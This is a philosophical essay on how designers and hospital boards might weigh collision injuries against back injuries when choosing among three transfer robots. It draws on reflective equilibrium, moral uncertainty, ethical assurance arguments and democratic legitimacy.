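Chang replies that a hard choice isn't about the meaning of a word. If it were indeterminate what someone should do, they could settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. Tossing a coin does seem a poor way to choose a career. But a defender of vagueness can say that the choice feels hard because of the stakes, and that people rightly take care over a decision that will shape their lives, even when no answer is definitely correct.

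For Slow and Medium, vagueness seems the better explanation, because the doubt is about where to draw a line on a scale. It also suggests a simpler policy, in which the board openly adopts a figure from the reasonable range, say 6, and uses it whenever it buys robots. Medium would then score 54 and Slow 48. A fixed figure would also stop the hospital from exchanging Medium Plus for Slow and then Slow for Medium. The board couldn't claim 6 was the only correct figure, but it could explain why it kept using it.

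### Whose commitment counts?

Suppose the manufacturer decides that Slow and Medium are on a par, declares itself "committed to nurses" and sells only Medium. A visitor whose wrist the robot breaks might reasonably ask why the company's idea of itself should have affected her. Chang describes commitment as creating a reason for oneself, mostly with examples of people shaping their own lives. Someone who commits to philosophy and ends up poor mainly bears the consequences themselves, but the manufacturer's commitment puts at risk other people who had no part in making it.

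The manufacturer could answer that its commitment doesn't have to justify the risk. If Slow and Medium are on a par, the facts already make both acceptable, and the commitment only selects one of them. This is a fair answer to the complaint that Medium is too dangerous, but not to the complaint that the manufacturer was the wrong party to choose. Two parents may both be acceptable guardians for a child, but a neighbour can't decide between them by committing to one. The manufacturer also gains from a sale, so it has an incentive to declare two robots on a par before anyone has looked carefully for a difference between them.

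Kozlovski sees the difficulty and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the people affected by a design should commit to a choice. In Kozlovski's example, the software that selects posts for a social media site might favour either a variety of opinions or opinions the user already shares. If the choice mainly affects users, each could pick a version, but if it affects society as a whole, the public or its government might have to decide.

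Visitors can't each pick their own robot, so the hospital system would need a collective decision. A vote or a panel, like a survey, would raise the problem of how much influence to give each group. It would also be misleading to call the result a shared commitment if the bystanders outvoted the nurses. Chang links group commitments to public deliberation, in which people offer one another reasons before they decide. If a panel worked that way and someone spoke for the patients who were too ill to attend, the hospital system could tell an injured visitor which people chose Medium and why. She might still disagree with them, but they would have had to consider her position.

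## What could make a choice of weights correct when ethical theories disagree?

An injured visitor could accept that a panel heard every side before it chose Medium, and still say it was wrong to give her injury so little weight. Suppose two designers, Ana and Ben, have read the same crash tests and sick-leave records and agree about how each kind of injury affects people. Ana thinks one collision injury should count as 5 back injuries, so she recommends Medium. Ben thinks it should count as 10, so he recommends Slow. No further test will settle their disagreement, because they already agree on everything a test could show.

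### What "correct" might mean

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or would agree to. For a realist, Ana and Ben are trying to discover the right value of w, as two surveyors might try to measure the height of a hill. At most one of them is right, unless the fact is vague enough to allow both figures. This fits the way people argue about injuries, since Ben doesn't think he is reporting a taste. But surveyors have instruments to check their answers, and a realist has to explain how anyone could tell whether a belief about w is true.

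Constructivists think that a moral claim is correct if it would result from the right kind of reasoning or agreement, and that there is no further fact for the reasoning to match. One can read Rawls's argument about imaginary choosers this way. On this view, Ana and Ben should ask which weight the procedure would produce. That makes moral knowledge less mysterious, but the answer depends on the procedure. Harsanyi's choosers would add up the injuries, while Rawls's might reject the robots altogether. A constructivist has to say why one procedure is right. If the reason is that it is fairer, fairness seems to be a value that the procedure didn't construct.

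Expressivists think that when Ana says w should be 5, she is expressing an attitude and not describing anything. The attitude is roughly a commitment to trading injuries at that rate and to wanting others to do the same. She and Ben disagree because they want things that can't both happen, though neither has misdescribed anything. Expressivism doesn't imply that all weights are equally good. That is itself a moral position, and an expressivist who cares about nurses will reject it. The philosopher Simon Blackburn has argued that expressivists can even talk of moral mistakes. Ana can say that her figure might be mistaken, for example, if she suspects that she would give it up after thinking more carefully. Critics ask what would make such a change of attitude an improvement rather than just a change.

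The difference between these views would matter if every nurse, patient and visitor agreed on w = 5 after a full and informed discussion. A realist would say they might all be wrong. A constructivist who thinks such agreement makes a weight correct would say they could not be wrong. An expressivist would have to decide whether to share their attitude. None of these views specifies a weight, so Ana can't win the argument by announcing she is a realist. Ben may be one too, and they would still have to give their reasons for 5 and for 10.

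### Where reasons come to an end

Ana might say that w should be 5 because a collision often takes away an elderly patient's independence. Ben could ask why independence matters so much, and then question her answer. If every reason needs another reason, the chain never ends and Ana never justifies anything.

There are two main ways to stop the regress. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from others, perhaps the belief that pain is bad. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another, as the answers in a crossword do. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) describes a lecture in which Van de Poel mentioned both. Asked how to show that privacy matters, he said one has to cite other values, such as moral autonomy. Eventually one reaches either a most fundamental value or a network of values that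 justify each other.

A starting point that everyone accepts is unlikely to yield a figure for w. Nobody disputes that pain is bad, but it doesn't follow that w should be 5 or 10. Many people reject the principles that are specific enough to yield a figure, such as "equal harms count equally, whoever causes them". A designer can't start from the injury statistics alone either. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, holds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgement. Coherentists don't need an undisputed starting point, but a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false.

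### Wide reflective equilibrium with the three robots

Most moral philosophers use some version of the method Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two agree. The equilibrium is "wide" if they have also considered rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from philosophy and the sciences. Suppose Ana tries this, and the crash tests suggest that the average collision injury is 1.5 times as bad for the victim as the average back injury.

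She begins with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She is confident that the hospital system shouldn't buy a robot as dangerous as Fast, that it would be wrong to leave all the robots in their crates, and that a nurse's pain matters as much as a visitor's. She also thinks Medium has the best motor, but she designed it, so she leaves that opinion out.

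Next she looks for a principle that would explain these judgements. If equal harms count equally, w is 1.5, and Fast comes first with a net benefit of 90, ahead of Medium with 81 and Slow with 57. That conflicts with her judgement about Fast, so she has to give up either the judgement or the principle. She tries another principle, that a harm the robot causes counts twice as much as one it fails to prevent. W is then 3, and Medium comes first.

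A principle also has to work in other cases. Suppose the manufacturer offers a feature that lets the robot catch falling patients. It would prevent 30 broken hips a year and cause 20 through the robot's grip, and every patient has the same chance of being helped and the same chance of being hurt. If caused harms count double, the 20 count as 40 and outweigh the 30, so the hospital system should refuse a feature that lowers every patient's risk of a broken hip. Ana finds this absurd, so she narrows the principle: a caused harm counts double only when it falls on someone who doesn't share in the benefit. The narrower principle permits the catching feature and still favours Medium over Fast, provided that bystanders gain little from the extra speed.

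To make the equilibrium wide, Ana then considers background theories. Hansson's account of risk as part of a fair exchange supports her narrower principle, but some psychological research counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes experiments in which areas of the brain associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than when they considered similar cases without personal contact. Peter Singer argues that such reactions evolved in circumstances that no longer exist, and have no moral significance. Ana may suspect that a visitor lying in a corridor moves her more than a nurse's sick note does. If she lowers her factor from 2 to 1.6, w is 2.4 and Medium is still best. Medium is best for any factor between about 1.4 and 5, so she doesn't need a precise one.

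The philosopher Norman Daniels adds a condition that stops people from counting the same judgement twice. If Ana accepted the fair-exchange account only because it counted against Fast, the account would give her principle no support beyond what her dislike of Fast already gave. But the account has other support. For instance, it explains why drivers are permitted to endanger one another.

Ben might follow the same steps and reach a factor of 6, which makes w equal to 9 and favours Slow. Scanlon recommends tracing such a disagreement to its source. Perhaps Ben started from the conviction that a hospital must never injure a visitor, and Ana can ask whether he would also forbid freshly mopped floors. If neither can find a fault in the other's reasoning, Scanlon allows that both views may be equally justified. A realist could still treat each equilibrium as evidence about the correct weight,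 but the two would support different weights.

### Trying the method with engineers

Engineers who use this method don't have to choose between applying fixed rules and judging every case afresh. Van den Hoven recommends it for computer ethics partly for this reason in *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology*, and adds that it isn't meant to reduce moral decisions to something like an algorithm.

In September 2008, eight professionals from fields such as water management and public policy tried a version of it on a fictional case. In the case, a chip factory discharges arsenic and lead. David Jackson, a young engineer, uses a more sensitive test than the law requires and finds that the factory sometimes exceeds the limits. The participants scored how responsible each character was for each task, from 0 to 4. They then discussed what makes a person responsible and scored the characters again.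 At first, five of the eight held Jackson largely or fully responsible for improving the test methods. After the discussion, most gave him little or no responsibility for it. The four who had argued about the question converged more than the four who had only listened.

The group didn't reach a consensus, and some participants said their scores had changed because the terms became clearer, not because their moral views had changed. A questionnaire about their general moral outlook also predicted their scores poorly. People with similar outlooks argued in similar ways but divided the responsibilities differently. The session is weak evidence because it involved eight people and nothing was at stake, but it suggests that knowing which moral theory Ana and Ben hold wouldn't be enough to predict their values of w.

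Van de Poel and Zwart (2010), in *Reflective equilibrium in R&D networks*, applied the method to a real project to develop a new sewage treatment technology. They argue that a group is more likely to reach a justified agreement if its members reflect on and learn from one another's views, and if the process is open to everyone concerned. They have in mind what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons that fit their own outlooks. A nurse might accept Medium because of the total number of injuries, and a visitor because it keeps her own risk below 1 in 10,000. If the visitor agreed only because everyone else had, the consensus would not justify choosing Medium. Such agreement may also be hard to reach, and *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* notes that Rawls left somewhat open the conditions under which it would form.

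### Does the method only tidy up prejudice?

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that believing something firmly doesn't make it credible. If people start the method with prejudices, they may end with the same prejudices, only better organized. Suppose everyone on a design team is young and healthy and thinks that confused patients who wander into a robot's path are partly to blame. The team might adopt the principle that an injury counts for half when the victim was careless. That would lower w and favor Fast, and the team's beliefs would fit together very well.

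Defenders reply that this danger mainly affects the narrow version of the method, in which people only make their existing opinions consistent. The wide version would require the team to consider what doctors know about dementia and what philosophers say about blame. The engineers presumably wouldn't blame a two-year-old for running in front of a robot, so they would have to explain how a patient who understands no more than the child could be careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that filtering out prejudices before starting would require moral standards, which would also need justifying.

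This is a good reply, but it doesn't guarantee that the engineers will think of the two-year-old. In one study the encyclopedia cites, the order and wording of moral problems affected the judgements of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A team therefore takes a risk if it relies on its own sense of having thought hard. It can reduce that risk by presenting cases in different orders and by asking people with other outlooks, such as the relatives of patients with dementia, to look for judgements that need defending.

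Singer complains that a method which absorbs every criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but points out that the method forbids anyone to treat one class of judgements as settled, or leave one out, before the reflection starts. This constrains a robot designer, who has to defend an official price list for injuries, a force limit in a standard and their own strong feelings about Fast against one another.

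### Acting on more than one theory

Ana may do all this and still be unsure which moral theory is right. This is called moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. Suppose she gives equal credence, or degree of belief, to a theory on which w is 1 and a theory on which w is 5. The best-developed proposal is that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. She would multiply each theory's score for a robot by her credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the robot with the highest total.

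| Design | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 5 | Expected score | Expected score if the w = 1 theory's units are multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 58 | 50 | 54 | 141 |
| Medium | 84 | 60 | 72 | 198 |
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 60 | 210 |

Medium has the highest expected score, because it is only slightly worse than Fast if w is 1 and much better if w is 5. But this assumes that a point under one theory is worth the same as a point under the other. If Ana multiplies the w = 1 theory's scores by four, the theory still ranks the robots in the same order, with the same ratios between their scores, but Fast now has the highest expected score. Any multiplier above 2.5 has this effect.

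The scores in the table are in back injuries, so adding them across theories assumes that a back injury is equally bad under both theories and that they differ only about collisions. Ana could just as well assume that a collision injury is equally bad under both and that they differ about backs. She would then measure everything in collision injuries, which divides the scores of the w = 5 theory by five. Slow, Medium and Fast would average 34, 48 and 52, so Fast would win, even though the robots, the injuries and Ana's credences are unchanged. Ana needs an exchange rate between the theories, and neither theory includes one.

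*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the rule in its title only for theories whose scores are measurable and comparable. William MacAskill and colleagues suggest in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that moral reality may contain a universal scale of choiceworthiness. Van de Poel points out in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) that even if such a scale existed, a decision-maker wouldn't know where on it to place each theory's scores.

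The difficulty is smaller when the theories are similar. If Ana's two theories differ only over how much extra weight to give to harms that a robot causes, they presumably place the same value on preventing a back injury. That would be a reason to use a prevented back injury as the common unit and choose Medium. A utilitarian and a Kantian may have no such point of agreement.

*Moral Uncertainty* also has a chapter on "variance voting", which rescales the theories so that their scores are equally spread out. With these three robots the spreads are already nearly equal, and Medium wins. But suppose the manufacturer adds the dangerous robot from the earlier scoring example, which prevents 125 back injuries a year and causes 100 collision injuries. It scores 25 if w is 1 and −375 if w is 5. Rescaling then shrinks the differences between the other three robots' scores under the w = 5 theory,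 and Fast wins. The supplier's product list can therefore affect the moral result here too. Ana could avoid this by measuring the spread over every possible robot, but she would have to say which robots those are.

She could avoid comparing theories by acting on the one she believes most, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. The result depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she has 30 per cent credence in w = 1 and divides the other 70 per cent equally among 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. All five favour Medium, but w = 1 is her favourite single theory, so she would have to choose Fast. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, also finds that the rule can sometimes lead to a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite series according to every theory the person has any credence in. Several other rules that avoid comparisons, including variance normalisation,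 have the same defect.

The choice of rule for combining ethical theories can matter as much as the choice of theory. Van de Poel imagines an official deciding on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 50 per cent credence in a theory of social justice, 30 per cent in utilitarianism and 20 per cent in libertarianism. Maximising expected choiceworthiness favours a full lockdown. Using each theory's ranking instead of its scores favours a partial one, and choosing the option whose lowest score is highest favours no lockdown. The official would need a reason to prefer one rule to another, which restarts the regress of reasons.

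Van de Poel's main objection is that people who impose risks on others should be able to give moral reasons for their decision, and an expected score isn't one. A nurse with an injured back would learn little from hearing that Medium scored 72. The objection is right about the score, but the hospital system could explain to her that it wasn't sure how much more a collision injury should count, and that Medium would be nearly the best choice if the answer was low and clearly the best if it was high. She could understand that reason and argue with it. But the reason depends on comparing the theories, so it is only as good as the exchange rate between them. Van de Poel would prefer to treat moral uncertainty as one consideration among others in a search for reflective equilibrium.

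### Ethical assurance arguments

Even a well-reasoned weight is of little use to a nurse or a visitor who can't see the reasoning. Safety engineers already write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to ethics, with a detailed template for the kind of ethics case that Menon and Alexander proposed. The template adapts the four principles of principlism, the theory from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. Justice here means a fair distribution of the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy, and it takes priority over the other three.

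The analysts first draw up tables of who benefits, who bears the remaining risks and whose autonomy suffers. They then compare the tables to find combinations that are unacceptable regardless of the total benefits and risks. No group may bear only risk, and people who bear risk for very little benefit must receive more benefit or compensation. Porter and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the machine if the analysts can't remove these combinations. Next, the analysts check that the machine won't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, a mixed team and the people affected, or their representatives, use reflective equilibrium to settle the remaining trade-offs. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the same pattern to an automated voice agent in healthcare.

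In the transfer-robot case, all three designs would fail at first, because a visitor who never becomes a patient bears a risk and gains nothing. The hospital system would have to offer her something, such as free parking and full compensation if a robot hurts her. But if it did this for every design, all three might pass. The people in the final discussion would then have to compare 30 back injuries with 4 or 14 collision injuries, and the four principles don't include a value for w.

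In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) imagine a city that wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with self-driving electric vehicles and compares three fleets. The plus and minus signs show changes from the present service.

| | Fleet A: 500 small cars | Fleet B: 250 small cars and 25 buses | Fleet C: 175 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide per day | 11,250 kg | 21,750 kg | 11,500 kg |
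| Transport for people travelling alone | ++ | + | no change |
| Their control over the journey | ++ | + | − |
| Transport for large families | −− | − | + |
| Transport for disabled permit holders | −− | −− | no change |
| Jobs for bus drivers | −− | − | −− |

Thresholds can remove some options. Fleet B emits 87 grams for each kilometre a passenger travels, so a limit of 50 grams would exclude it, but a limit of 100 would not. Fleet C is at least as good as the others on most counts, but it is bad for bus drivers and gives people travelling alone less control over whom they ride with. McDermid and colleagues suggest changing the plan by retraining the drivers, letting disabled people bring their own cars into the centre, and adding some small cars to the shuttles.

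These are sensible changes, and a city that had only multiplied scores by weights might not have thought of them. But the small cars are less safe than the shuttles, so each one the city adds gives up some safety for someone who prefers to travel alone. The example doesn't determine how many to add. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how the discussion leading to reflective equilibrium would go, and the city would have to settle a weight in that discussion. An assurance argument makes it easier to find where someone made a moral judgement and to challenge it.

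### Who may decide?

McDermid and colleagues think it is too much to expect a technically trained engineer to have the competence or the responsibility to make all these judgements. They distinguish three levels of control: governments and regulators set laws and limits, managers choose the overall system, and engineers supply the analysis and the technical design. For the transfer robots, a regulator might cap the risk to each bystander, the hospital system's board would choose between Slow and Medium, and the engineers would tell the board how many injuries to expect. A programmer who set w while writing the robot's software would be making the board's decision.

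*Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the Australian robotics roadmap, describes a project at the Australian National University whose members hold that designers face the same moral disagreements as everyone else. The members think democracy is the only workable way anyone has found to deal with such disagreement without mass oppression, so societies should choose their robots' values democratically, within the limits of fundamental rights. Since a parliament can hardly vote on the speed of every patient lift, it can instead decide who sets the speed and to whom they must answer.

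A decision is legitimate if the people who made it had the right to make it, which gives others a reason to go along with it even if they disagree. Suppose the board publishes the injury figures, hears from nurses, patients and visitors, and votes to use a w of 6. Ben, who prefers 10, should probably accept the vote and help install Medium, but it is less clear that he should also conclude that 6 is correct.

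Rawls contrasted two kinds of fair procedure. The winner of a fair bet is entitled to the money because there is no other standard for who should have it. A criminal trial has a separate standard, whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a perfectly fair trial can convict an innocent person. Choosing w seems more like a trial. Board members deciding how to vote will ask how bad a broken hip is and whether it matters that the robot caused it. If their vote made a weight correct, they would have nothing to think about beforehand. A constructivist can reply that only an ideal procedure, with full information and no pressure from suppliers, makes a weight correct. The board's actual vote is then, at best, evidence of what the ideal procedure would produce.

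The result of a fair procedure may be quite good evidence of which weights are correct, because the procedure brings in facts and arguments that the board would otherwise miss. Some ethicists therefore propose a collective form of reflective equilibrium, which combines ethical theories with the public's judgements, as found in interviews and surveys. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that policymakers can neither base a policy simply on the strongest public intuitions nor ignore them. When theory and intuition conflict, however, somebody has to decide which to revise, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* concedes that it isn't yet clear how.

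How much a fair vote can justify therefore depends on how narrowly the reasons limit the choice of weight. If "better" is vague and no single figure between 5 and 10 is correct, the board's vote for 6 is enough to justify 6, and an equally fair vote for 9 would have justified 9. But a vote can't justify a figure that the reasons rule out. Suppose all 110,000 nurses and bystanders vote, and the bystanders, who outnumber the nurses ten to one, set w at 40. The hospital system would then have to leave the robots unused. If the crash tests had shown that the average collision injury was 1.5 times as bad as a back injury, a nurse who hurt her back the following year could fairly object that the majority had treated her injury as almost nothing, even though everyone had been allowed to vote.
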